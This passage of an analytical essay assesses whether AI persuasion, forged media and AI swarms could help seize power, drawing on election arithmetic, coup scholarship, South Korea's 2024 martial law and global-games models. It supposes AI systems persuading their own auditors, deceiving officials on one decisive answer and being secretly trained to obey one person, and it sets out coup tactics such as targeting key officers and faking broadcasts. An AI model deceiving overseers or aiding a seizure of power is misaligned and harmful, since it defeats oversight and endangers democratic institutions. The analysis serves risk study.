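An AI can also influence people without trying to persuade them. If a minister asks for a one-page summary of an 80-page report on free buses, the AI has to leave out most of the report. A summary that opens with passenger numbers and one that opens with costs could both be accurate but lead to different decisions.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw imitation search results on publicly debated issues. Those who also saw an AI summary reported attitudes, intentions and support for policies closer to the summary's position than those who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but did not change intentions or policy support more.

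Writing assistants can have a similar effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how people write with an assistant whose suggestions for finishing their sentences all favour one side of the debate over whether social media is good for society. It cites earlier experiments in which biased assistants changed the opinions people expressed in their writing and those they held afterwards. It also notes that an assistant with no deliberate bias still has to choose which examples and arguments to offer.

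No published experiment appears to have measured how people's views change when they put ordinary political questions to an unmodified chatbot. The effects could go in different directions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research finding that most larger models lean slightly left, which would push all users the same way. It also cites a finding that chatbots validate people's beliefs almost 50% more than other people do, which would instead strengthen each user's existing views.

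People sometimes let an AI choose their words on important matters and later regret it. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages Claude wrote for them, often to romantic partners, and later felt the words were not their own. They found clear signs of regretted or misguided actions in only 0.018% of conversations. Still, an official who signs an AI's draft without thinking hard about it has acted on it, even if the draft didn't change the official's mind.

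### Officers, officials, judges and executives

No study has measured how well AI can persuade military officers, senior officials, judges or company executives on high-stakes decisions. One reason it might work is that the number of office-holders a plotter needs, though it varies, is usually tiny compared with the number of voters in an election. An AI that could spend only a few minutes on each voter could spend months on one general, using the general's speeches, career history and known quarrels.

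Many office-holders may also come to rely on AI for advice. According to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), AI-assisted writing is already common in politics and law. An adviser that has been right hundreds of times earns a kind of trust that a stranger in a persuasion experiment lacks. An AI adviser could be honest about everything except the one decision that mattered. If an official checks one answer in 20 at random, that single false answer has a 95% chance of going unchecked.

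The people who oversee AI are an especially important case. An auditor cannot simply refuse to read what a system writes, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with harmful goals could use persuasion on its auditors.

However, the known extreme cases are a poor guide to how a chosen target would respond. They involve the few people who responded out of hundreds of millions of users, much as a cult leader's followers are the few who responded to the leader. If 1 person in 1,000 were highly susceptible, a group of 500 officials would have a 39% chance of including at least one, but that person might have little power. The true rate among officials could be lower, because many have passed security or medical checks, or higher, because powerful people may be used to flattery and enjoy it.

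Extreme beliefs also tend to make people conspicuous. Two of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study felt a need to report their discoveries to authorities such as the media or security services, which a plotter would want to avoid. A general who announced that an AI had awakened would probably lose command before helping the plotter. The plotter needs somebody who holds one extreme belief, keeps it secret, and otherwise seems normal.

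An office-holder's colleagues are another obstacle. A general's orders pass through staff officers and lawyers, a judge's ruling can be appealed, and an executive's rivals have reason to look for mistakes. Ministers have always had advisers with biases and private ambitions. These advisers often influence policy but rarely control a minister completely, partly because they compete with other advisers for the minister's attention.

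These procedures do not always work in time. In Britain, West Midlands Police supported a ban on Israeli football fans with evidence that included a match an AI had made up. Critics found the error, and the head of the force left in January 2026, but the game the fans were banned from had already been played. If false evidence helped a coup succeed, a correction two months later may do nothing to reverse it.

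Colleagues also provide less protection if they all consult the same AI. Suppose three people review a misleading memo, and each has a 70% chance of spotting the problem. If they work independently, the memo gets past all three less than 3% of the time. If they all read the same AI's summary instead of the memo, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the memo could get through as much as 30% of the time.

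## How many people must be persuaded

A persuader with deep influence over only a few people needs a route to power that requires only a few. A few dozen officers can decide the outcome of a coup, and twenty thousand voters can decide a close election, while an uprising may need millions of people in the streets.

### Elections

Joe Biden beat Donald Trump by 7,060,140 votes in 2020, but the Electoral College decides American presidential elections state by state. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that Trump needed 42,921 more votes to win Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, the sum of Biden's margins in those states plus one vote in each. Winning all three would only have tied the Electoral College, as NPR (2020) points out. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, with one vote for each state's delegation, and Republicans controlled most delegations.

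Since each switcher changes the margin by two, about 21,500 switchers would have been enough. The table shows how many conversations it would take to persuade that many people if each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 points, as Chen and colleagues assumed for their chatbot, and if everyone persuaded had supported the other side. Georgia counted about 5 million votes (Newkirk 2020, *It's official*) and Wisconsin nearly 3.3 million (akashic.app, using election data from MIT). Arizona counted about 3.4 million.

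| State | Biden's margin | Switchers needed | Conversations needed | Conversations as a share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 10,457 | 5,229 | 104,600 | 3.1% |
| Georgia | 11,779 | 5,890 | 117,800 | 2.4% |
| Wisconsin | 20,682 | 10,342 | 206,800 | 6.3% |
| All three | 42,918 | 21,461 | 429,200 | 3.7% |

Campaign chatbots get replies from about 1% of the people they text, so 429,200 conversations would take about 43 million texts. The three states counted fewer than 12 million votes in total. A campaign that texted every voter once would have about 117,000 conversations and win about 5,800 switchers, roughly a quarter of the number it needed. It could text everybody four times, but people who ignored the first three texts are unlikely to answer the fourth at the same rate.

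An effect of 5 points is also a generous assumption for a presidential election, in which Lin and colleagues' chatbots added 2 points or less to a candidate's stated vote. With a 2-point effect, the campaign would need more than a million conversations. If only a third of that effect lasted until election day, it would need about 3 million, or one conversation for every four voters.

A company whose chatbot people already consult would not have to send any texts. If a tenth of the voters in each state asked the chatbot about the election, it would have nearly 1.2 million conversations, and an effect of 5 points would easily flip all three states. An effect of 2 points would win about 23,000 switchers, which would be enough in total, but there would be more than needed in Georgia and only 6,600 of the 10,342 needed in Wisconsin. Biden would lose the other two states and still become president.

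These calculations also depend on hindsight about which states were close. Just under 80,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the 2016 election for Trump, but of those states, only Wisconsin was among the three closest that decided the 2020 election. A planner in the summer of 2020 would have had to cover all six states that the campaigns later fought over in court. The three of these that were less close counted about 14 million votes, so covering them as thoroughly would more than double the number of conversations.

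The planner also couldn't have known the margins in advance. Biden won Arizona by 0.3 points, far less than the usual error in a poll. To overcome a possible 2-point deficit in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, a campaign would need to switch 1% of their voters. That would take about 2.3 million conversations if one in 20 switched a voter. If the national vote had decided the election, Trump would have needed to switch 3.5 million voters, which would have taken about 71 million conversations. The number he actually needed was small because of the electoral system, and a persuader can't count on the next election being as close.

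Whoever wins an election gets an office with legal limits. Exceeding those limits, or taking office without an election, requires the cooperation of people with guns.

### Coups

Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (1968, revised 2016), a handbook written from the plotters' point of view, explains why a coup can ignore most of an army. The only forces that matter are those close enough and well enough equipped to intervene, usually in the capital, during the 12 to 24 hours before the plotters control the machinery of government. In 1967, Portugal's armed forces had about 150,000 people, but around 100,000 soldiers were in Africa, and the air force could fly back only about a thousand a day. Many of those at home had little training or no transport. Luttwak estimates that three or four battalions, perhaps 4,000 people, could have intervened effectively.

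Most of those 4,000 would not need persuading either. Luttwak counts 15 leaders in a typical battalion of 1,000: ten company commanders and five officers at headquarters. The platoon commanders bring the total to 45. Four battalions therefore have between 60 and 180 leaders. The plotters need only some of them, since a well-infiltrated battalion can join a coup even if a few of its leaders stay loyal to the government.

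Plotters need even less from units they only want to keep away. Luttwak calls this neutralising a unit, as the colonel does when she keeps her regiment in barracks. A unit that must fly to the capital depends on pilots, airport staff and radio operators, so a few of them can stop it by not doing their jobs. Luttwak considers such technicians safer to recruit than commanders, and thinks each one is more useful.

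The hard part is knowing which people must be persuaded. In some armies, battalions take their orders directly from general headquarters, and the divisional commanders between them have high rank but no real control. Winning over one of these commanders would gain a persuader very little, because the battalions would probably question or report any order he gave.

Some coups have succeeded with small forces. Salah Jadid took power in Syria in 1966 with two brigades whose officers were his political and ethnic allies. During the war with Israel the next year, he refused to send the two best brigades to the front because his government might fall without them. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening.

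More people must be persuaded when power is spread out. In Nigeria in January 1966, young officers killed the federal prime minister and the powerful ruler of the Northern Region. But acting in two capitals overextended them, and the army's senior officer took power. Civilians can also stop troops. In 1917, the Russian railway workers' union helped defeat General Kornilov's march on Petrograd by refusing to run the trains that carried his soldiers.

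Anyone the plotters approach may report them. Luttwak thinks reporting is the natural response, because an officer gets a certain reward for loyalty and an uncertain one for joining. Suppose each officer has a 5% chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody has reported it is 46% after 15 approaches and 10% after 45. If a better persuader reduced the risk to 1% per officer, the chance after 45 approaches would be 64%. Alarming fewer people may therefore matter more to plotters than converting more of them. No persuasion experiment has measured the risk of being reported, because participants had nobody to report to and no reason to do it.

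Luttwak also says that a family, clan or ethnic link with the planners usually decides whether an officer joins. An AI has no such links, so it would probably need a trusted human to make the approach. It could still help to find suitable officers, for instance by searching old promotion lists for those who have fallen behind their classmates.

### Who obeyed in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law to overcome an opposition majority in the National Assembly. The Assembly has 300 members, and a majority of them can vote to end martial law. Yoon therefore had to keep at least 150 members away from the vote.

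Most of the people at the top did what Yoon wanted. The Constitutional Court found that he summoned the national police chief to a safe house hours before the declaration, and that the chief later carried out his orders despite knowing they were unlawful (Newsday). Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Soldier and the Democratic State* reports that military leaders also readily accepted the orders. Police vehicles blocked the Assembly's front gates, and about 1,500 soldiers went to the building. The special forces among them did not know the true purpose of their mission. Their superiors had told them that the situation with North Korea was serious.

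Armed troops entered the grounds around midnight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Political Turmoil in Korea on the 11th*. Yoon himself told them to block the vote, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, but many did not try very hard to do so. Some reports suggest that lower-ranking soldiers refused their orders, and I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, describes some soldiers and police acting half-heartedly and others actively resisting. An opposition aide told The Korea Daily, in *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders*, that the troops seemed to deliberately ignore lawmakers getting in, some by climbing over walls. *2024 South Korean martial law crisis* records that 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law at 1:02 a.m. and that Yoon lifted it at 4:30.

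The vote would have failed if 40 more members had not got in. Yoon had the defence minister, the police chief and several major commands, close to the list Luttwak's method would produce, but they were not enough. That method works best where soldiers obey a properly issued order without thinking, as Luttwak says they did in Egypt in 2013. One of the units at the Assembly, the 1st Airborne Brigade, had played a pivotal part in South Korea's 1979 military coup. In 2024, the plan also needed hundreds of ordinary soldiers to use force against unarmed citizens and legislators, and the soldiers could see that there were no North Koreans in the building.

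A persuader who wanted to close that gap would have had about an hour to convince soldiers already at the doors. Persuading legislators to stay away would have been easier. While the vote was in doubt, the ruling party's leader called its members to the Assembly, but its floor leader told them to gather at party headquarters instead. A few well-chosen messages might have kept more members away, although most of those who voted belonged to the opposition and had strong reasons to come.

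A convincing emergency might also have made more soldiers obey, and Yoon had apparently tried to create one. On 4 December 2026, an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years in prison for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). An AI could invent evidence of an attack much more easily, but officers who asked their own border units would learn that no attack had happened.

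Yoon argued that the declaration was only a warning to the opposition, which would mean the soldiers had not stopped a serious attempt to take power. Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the Constitutional Court rejected this argument when it removed him from office. Yoon's acceptance of the vote also helped, since a South Korean president had ignored a similar one in 1952.

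### Mass resistance

Thousands of people protested against martial law in Seoul, and much larger protests have brought down governments. The best-known estimate of how large they need to be comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, whose "3.5% rule" is that no government has withstood a challenge in which 3.5% of its population took part in a peak event. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people.

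The figure counts the people observed taking part in a single event, usually a demonstration. It leaves out sympathisers at home and does not add up attendance over a whole campaign, as The Commons Library explains. It came from a dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all aiming to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. A campaign counted as successful if it achieved its goals within a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the result.

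Two movements have since turned out to be exceptions. The uprising in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and the Center for American Progress lists Brunei in 1962 as the other exception. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, now calls the rule "a tendency, rather than a law". Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, so smaller movements can also threaten a government. Alexei Anisin, cited in the encyclopedia article *3.5% rule*, objects that the original dataset left out failed nonviolent uprisings, which would make large movements look more reliable than they are. Chenoweth and a colleague have since expanded and corrected the dataset.

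Nobody knows whether the 3.5% rule holds when people deliberately aim for that figure, as a persuader might. The movements in the data reached that size after long organising and had much wider support. A crowd of the same size that an AI had persuaded to turn out for one afternoon might lack both the organising and the wider support.

A crowd of 12 million Americans would also be very hard to assemble. AI conversations added 13 to 20 petition signatures per 100 people, but joining a risky protest is a much bigger commitment. If we guess that conversations would lead one more person in 100 to join, an AI would need 1.2 billion of them to bring out 12 million people, or more than four with every adult in the country. Real movements grow because people bring their friends and large crowds encourage others to join, and a persuader would have to rely on this too.

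Mass protest also seems to work less well than it used to. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 1900 to 2019 and allowed the effect of mass mobilisation to vary over time. They found that mobilisation made transitions to democracy more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, but had no detectable effect on them before or after. For most of the twentieth century, mobilisation also made autocratic leaders more likely to lose office, but since 2010 that effect has been indistinguishable from zero. They cite Chenoweth's finding that the success rate of nonviolent movements fell from over 65% in the 1990s to 34% after 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, where Chenoweth works, gives an even lower figure for mass movements that demand democracy, about 10% since 2010.

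This trend favours a usurper who expects to face an uprising over anyone who hopes to start one. An uprising is also an awkward way for one person to gain power. Dahl and colleagues note that nonviolent campaigns tend to produce broad coalitions, which leave less opportunity for any single group to monopolise power afterwards.

### The people a ruler needs

Somebody who has taken power still depends on supporters to keep it. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out selectorate theory. The selectorate is everybody who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a direct presidential election with two candidates, the selectorate is the voters and the winning coalition is slightly more than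 half of them. In a junta, the selectorate might be the senior officers and the winning coalition a dozen of them.

The theory predicts that rulers keep small and large coalitions loyal in different ways. Suppose two hypothetical rulers each have $600 million to spend on their supporters.

| | Democracy | Junta |
|---|---|---|
| Selectorate | 10 million voters | 300 senior officers |
| Winning coalition | about 5 million | 12 |
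| Money per coalition member | $120 | $50 million |
| A defector's chance of a place in the next coalition | about 50% | 4% |

The democratic leader will do better to spend the money on something everybody can use, such as free buses, than on payments of $120 each. The junta's leader can make twelve officers very rich. In the simplest version of the theory, a rival who takes over will pick a new coalition from the whole selectorate, so an officer who defects has only a 12 in 300 chance of keeping a place. This gives the officers a strong reason to stay loyal, and the leader can replace a disloyal one with any of the 288 others.

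A persuader has to change only a dozen minds to win over a junta, but each member has $50 million at stake, which the persuader can match only with promises. Individual voters are easier to move because they lose very little by changing sides, but there are millions of them.

The size of the winning coalition differs from the number of people who must change their minds. Biden's coalition had 81 million voters, but Trump needed only 21,461 of them to switch, because 74 million people already supported him. A ruler whose generals are loyal for other reasons may need to persuade almost no one, while an AI that wants power for itself starts with no coalition.

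### Replacing people with machines

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI could shrink the winning coalition to far fewer than a dozen people. It says mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Human reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and robots that obey one person would remove it. AI workers could also keep offices and factories running through a general strike. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped.

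In South Korea, machines that followed the president's orders would have kept the legislators out of the Assembly if physically able to. They would not have ignored legislators getting past them or worried about later consequences. Human soldiers have good reason to worry. A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, and the former commander of one of the special forces units at the Assembly received 12 years in August, as Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026) reports. A ruler with enough obedient machines would need much less persuasion, and none at the point where Yoon's plan failed.

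However, somebody has to give the ruler those machines. A president who wants robots that put presidential orders above the law needs a legislature to pay for them, generals to accept them, engineers to build them that way and judges to allow it. Forethought suggests that a leader could ask an advanced AI for political advice on getting such systems into the military. It says the arguments might be that the president is the lawful commander-in-chief, that a rival country is catching up, and that extra safeguards would cause delays.

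Persuasion could be more useful at this stage than during a coup, because the request sounds more reasonable. An officer asked to storm a parliament knows that it is a crime, whereas a legislator who votes for a defence contract may never suspect that it could help somebody seize power. The legislator also takes no personal risk, much like a participant in a persuasion experiment. Persuading a few dozen members of the right committees might be enough.

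Buying an army takes years and happens partly in public, which gives the persuader's opponents time to object. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Under those rules, a would-be ruler would have to persuade several companies and the officials who check their systems, and keep all of them from sharing information with one another.

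Some of the routes Forethought describes need less open persuasion. The head of an AI company might secretly train systems to obey him, and other AI systems might do the technical work without any employees finding out. The military would then only have to believe that robots running the trained systems were safe. Persuasion could help by reassuring a doubtful inspector, but hiding a secret loyalty from expert tests takes technical skill, which a system that was only good at persuasion would lack.

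## Coups and the expectation of who will win

Until rulers have armies of obedient machines, a coup will depend on what human officers do in the first few hours. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want to be on the winning side and avoid fighting other soldiers, so they join whichever side they expect everyone else to join. If this is right, plotters need to convince a colonel that the president has already lost, not that the president is bad, and she needs to believe it only for the first few hours.

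### Battles, elections and coordination games

According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains that Singh rejects two views that other scholars hold. One treats a coup as a small battle, in which the side with more force and better tactics wins. The other treats it as an election among officers, in which each side tries to convince the undecided that its cause is right.

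Orbach uses Luttwak as the main example of the battle view, which is slightly unfair. In the preface to the revised *Coup d'État*, Luttwak calls a coup a form of politics that "requires guns as an aid to persuasion" and says it rarely succeeds if the plotters use them much.

Singh's evidence comes from 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of them successful, and from 300 hours of interviews with participants. He sorted the attempts by whether their leaders were generals, the majors and colonels who command the fighting units, or captains, junior officers and enlisted soldiers. Coups led by higher ranks were more likely to succeed. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar pattern in 477 attempts up to 2017. The 286 attempts by plotters outside the political elite were much less likely to succeed than those by insiders.

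This pattern fits the coordination view, because other officers will more readily believe a general than a captain who says that the army has changed sides. But Sutton (2016) points out in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, that generals may also command more force. Singh's other statistical evidence is that coups succeed more often where earlier ones have succeeded, which is ambiguous too. Past successes could make officers expect another, or governments in those places could keep falling because they are weak.

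The interviews are more direct evidence. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh spoke to said their political beliefs had little influence on which side they took. They felt they had to pick the likely winner, for their own sake and for their soldiers'. Officers may prefer to remember their choice this way, since protecting one's soldiers sounds better than having supported a failed coup out of conviction. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana.

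Orbach offers two cases in which loyalty mattered a great deal. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, the conspirators told other officers that the whole army was with them, and for a few hours this partly worked. Then Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even supporters began to desert. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied the city centre, and the undecided began to wonder if the rebels would win. The rebellion was doomed once Emperor Hirohito, whom both sides regarded as divine, ordered the army to put it down.

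These cases limit what a persuader can do with the coordination view, but they don't refute it. An officer's guess about what other officers will do depends partly on what she thinks they care about. German officers thought few soldiers would turn against Hitler while he lived, so the claim that everybody had done so stopped being believable once they learned he was alive.

### A game with two officers

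Suppose a coup will succeed only if both a colonel and a brigadier across town join it. An officer who joins loses 0.4, in effort and danger, whether or not the coup succeeds. If it succeeds, each officer gains 1. The table shows the colonel's payoff first and the brigadier's second.

| | Brigadier joins | Brigadier stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel joins | 0.6, 0.6 | −0.4, 0 |
| Colonel stays loyal | 0, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

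When two officers must each decide whether to join a coup or stay loyal, each does best by making the choice they expect the other to make. Both joining and both staying loyal are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither officer can gain by changing course alone.

The colonel should join if she thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the brigadier will. A persuader who raises her estimate from 35% to 45% changes her decision without changing her opinion of the president.

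Because there are two equilibria, the table doesn't show which one will occur. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that this problem disappears if each player is slightly unsure of the true stakes. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, both players then choose the action that would be best if the other were equally likely to join or stay loyal. Here they would join, since a 50% chance of the other joining is more than the 40% needed to make joining worthwhile. If joining cost 0.6, they would stay loyal.

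### A whole officer corps

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the same idea to large groups, first to speculators attacking a currency and then more widely in their survey *Global Games* (2000). *Morris-Shin and Global Games* (Angeletos 2004) gives a simple version that also works for coups. The regime's strength, θ, is the share of officers who must join to bring it down. An officer who joins loses c, and gains b if the regime falls. That gain includes both being rewarded for joining and avoiding punishment for staying loyal to the losing side.

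If everybody knew that θ was 0.5, there would again be two equilibria, one in which all the officers join and one in which none do. Suppose instead that each officer has only her own estimate of θ, with errors that follow a bell curve of width σ, and no other information. The threshold below which the regime falls, θ*, follows in five steps:

1. Each officer joins if her estimate is below some cut-off, x*. If the regime's true strength is θ, the share who join is Φ((x* − θ)/σ), where Φ is the standard function for the share of a bell curve below a given point. The weaker the regime, the more officers join.
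2. At the threshold, exactly enough officers join to bring the regime down, so Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*.
3. An officer whose estimate is exactly x* must be indifferent between joining and staying loyal. For her, b × the probability that the regime falls = c.
4. She thinks the true strength is equally likely to be above or below her estimate, with the same bell curve around it. The probability that it is below θ* is therefore Φ((θ* − x*)/σ), which equals 1 − Φ((x* − θ*)/σ). By step 2, that is 1 − θ*.
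5. So b(1 − θ*) = c, which gives θ* = 1 − c/b.

If b = 1 and c = 0.4, the threshold is 0.6. A regime falls if bringing it down takes 60% of the officers or fewer, and survives if it takes more.

Near the threshold, small differences in the regime's strength have large effects on how many officers join. If officers' estimates are typically wrong by about 0.05, the cut-off x* is 0.613. When the true strength is 0.55, about 90% of officers join and the regime falls. When it is 0.65, only 23% join. In the second case, a plotter could still win by making the regime look 0.1 weaker to every officer, as long as nobody allowed for the deception. Convincing officers that the cost of joining is 0.3 instead of 0.4 would also work, because it would raise the threshold to 0.7.

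The model leaves out a lot. In the model, all officers count equally and decide at the same moment without talking to one another. In a real army, a few commanders near the capital matter far more than the rest, and they can call one another before deciding.

### Why a broadcast counts for more than a whisper

According to Good Authority, Singh's argument draws on the work of Michael Chwe, whose book *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains public ceremonies as a way to create common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An officer who hears on national radio that the president has fled learns more than one who hears it privately, because she also learns that every other officer has probably heard it and is now wondering what the others will do.

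In Angeletos's equations, a broadcast can move the threshold much more than it moves any officer's own estimate of the regime's strength. Suppose the officers' own estimates have a typical error of 0.05, and they also hear a broadcast with a typical error of 0.2. A sensible officer gives the broadcast only about 6% of the weight in her final estimate, so if it suggests a strength of 0.4 instead of 0.6, her estimate falls by just over 0.01. But the threshold rises from about 0.61 to 0.76, because she expects every other officer to be slightly more willing to join, and knows that they expect the same of her.

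If the broadcast's typical error falls below about 0.14, some broadcasts make two equilibria possible again. Officers with the same information might then all join the coup or all stay loyal, depending on what they expect of one another.

Singh therefore advises plotters to seize the main broadcaster, as handbooks on coups have always said. They should use it to announce that they have already won and that the rest of the army has accepted this, rather than to explain why they are right. Officers who believe the announcement join the coup, and their support makes the announcement true.

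A public announcement, even a dull one, creates common knowledge better than a brilliant private argument. This is a disadvantage for chatbots, the kind of AI that did best in the persuasion experiments, because their conversations are private. A chatbot could tell each of 15 officers that the other 14 had joined the coup, and an officer who believed it would have a reason to join too. But she would know that the others might not have heard the same thing, and any two of them could discover the lie by comparing notes.

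Governments can also distort what people hear. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011) adds a regime that can spend resources to look stronger than it is. The citizens in the model are perfectly rational and know that the regime has this incentive. The distortion still improves the regime's chances because it exploits differences in what individual citizens believe. A companion paper, *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes* (Edmond 2007), finds that even rational citizens may misjudge how much manipulation there is.

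Edmond's model separates the quantity of information from its reliability. Once citizens have enough information, more of it helps the regime, whereas more reliable information can hurt it. A percentage increase in reliability has exactly twice as large an effect as the same percentage increase in quantity. Generative AI probably increases the quantity of political information and makes it less reliable, and in the model both changes could help the regime. However, the model allows only the regime to manipulate information, and plotters with AI could do so too.

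*The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a ruler who can try to look strong by acting first to make an attack less attractive. When people's private information is poor, this signalling helps a strong ruler but harms a weak one.

### Three broadcasts

On the evening of 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 Civil Guards took Spain's parliament hostage, and General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The plotters let other commanders believe that King Juan Carlos approved of the coup. The king telephoned regional commanders to tell them he did not. At about 1:15 a.m. he appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered the authorities to uphold the constitution. Milans del Bosch withdrew his tanks in the early hours, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

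Each commander learned where the king stood from the telephone calls, and after the broadcast each knew that all the others had heard it too. It is hard to say which mattered more, since the calls may have decided the outcome before the king went on air. But the plot depended on a false belief about where he stood, and it failed soon after he corrected that belief in public.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 is Singh's best evidence against the battle view. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who opposed them from the Russian parliament. They handled television badly. The acting president's hands shook at a press conference, and the state news showed Yeltsin standing on a tank. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's side then spread misinformation that the plotters were decrepit old generals whose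 officers were abandoning them in large numbers, and the plotters themselves became almost certain that their troops would not obey and cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

The case offers less support for Singh's finding about rank, since these plotters were as senior as anyone could be. It also doesn't show that the misinformation was decisive. Many soldiers may have been unwilling to fire on the crowd outside the parliament, in which case Yeltsin was exaggerating something true.

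In July 2016, Turkish plotters seized a major television station and broadcast that they had taken control, much as Singh would have recommended. But they had failed to kill or capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who appeared on another channel by video call from a phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, all the main opposition parties condemned the coup, and it collapsed. Orbach concludes that no single broadcast can now make a coup look finished, because there are too many other channels. He also concludes that Singh is too quick to dismiss street protests. Luttwak revised *Coup d'État* to make a similar point about broadcasting, writing that plotters gain little from seizing "the radio station" when even a very small country may have a dozen.

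Each coup failed while someone officers or the public recognised was free to contradict the plotters. An AI that could impersonate such a person would seem to give plotters the recognised voice they lacked.

### Forged announcements and invented crowds

A captain who starts a coup is unlikely to convince other officers that the army is behind him. A convincing fake video of the chief of staff endorsing the coup could make it look, for a few hours, as if senior commanders were leading it. Plotters could also forge orders, recordings of neighbouring commanders promising support, and footage of cheering crowds in cities that officers couldn't see from their barracks.

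Coordinated fake accounts could make the forgery look like common knowledge. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes swarms of AI agents that keep persistent identities, work towards a shared goal, vary what they write and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. Such a swarm could create a "synthetic consensus" by posting the same view in many separate communities. In an extreme case, it might get people to accept "emergency" measures by spreading doubt about courts and election officials and inventing civic leaders who endorse the measures.

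Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and the history of cruder operations is not very encouraging for plotters. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But a swarm in a coup would be trying to change what officers expected other people to do, which may be easier than changing the officers' politics.

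It would also need to do so only briefly, so it would matter little that persuasive effects fade over weeks and months. A false belief that the army has changed sides has to last only until enough officers act on it to make it true.

### Why forgery may not work

The more officers know about forgery, the less they will learn from any announcement. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 30% chance that the general staff supports a coup, and that the coup will succeed only with the staff's support. If the staff supports the coup, it will certainly announce its support. If it doesn't, somebody may forge an announcement of support.

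| Chance of a forgery if the staff does not support the coup | Officer's estimate after hearing the announcement |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

If an officer values success at 1 and the burden of joining at 0.4, she will join whenever she puts the chance of success above 40%. She would therefore still act on the announcement if she thought there was an even chance it was forged. Plotters lose this advantage only when officers expect forgeries about two thirds of the time. Armies could train officers to be that suspicious, but most officers today probably aren't.

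Widespread distrust would also weaken genuine messages. An officer who ignores a forged message from a general might also have ignored the real one from the king of Spain. If nobody believes any announcement, most officers will presumably wait in barracks, which usually helps the government, though not if the plotters already hold the palace. Iachan and Nenov (2014) use a general model of this kind to show that worse information makes a regime's fall more likely under some payoffs, so confusion does not automatically favour the side in power.

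Officers can also check what they are told. If ten commanders each have an independent 30% chance of reaching somebody who knows the truth, the chance that all of them fail is less than 3%. AI can imitate a voice on the telephone, but it can't easily fake a password agreed in person or a face-to-face meeting. Plotters would have to cut officers off from people who know the truth or hold the chief of staff somewhere without a phone. A standalone persuader can't do either without human accomplices, and if they already hold the chief of staff, they have carried out part of an ordinary coup.

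Governments can use the same tools, and they already control the official channels. In June 2026, Nigeria's military headquarters disowned a viral video that falsely portrayed the chief of defence staff (allAfrica, *Nigeria*, 2026). *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ethiopia's government already organises a "media army" of paid activists and influencers, whose work AI could make cheaper and faster. A government could also use forgery to hide a successful attack on it. If the 1944 bomb had killed Hitler, Goebbels could have used today's tools to broadcast forged speeches in Hitler's voice.

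Many people would not see an online forgery. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which radio was still the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries. They add that the minority with internet access includes many of the journalists and officials whose posts later reach radio audiences, so a forgery could spread indirectly.

### Real coups and synthetic media

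No known coup has succeeded or failed because of synthetic media. As of October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues had found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, and they expect people working with AI to be the more immediate danger.

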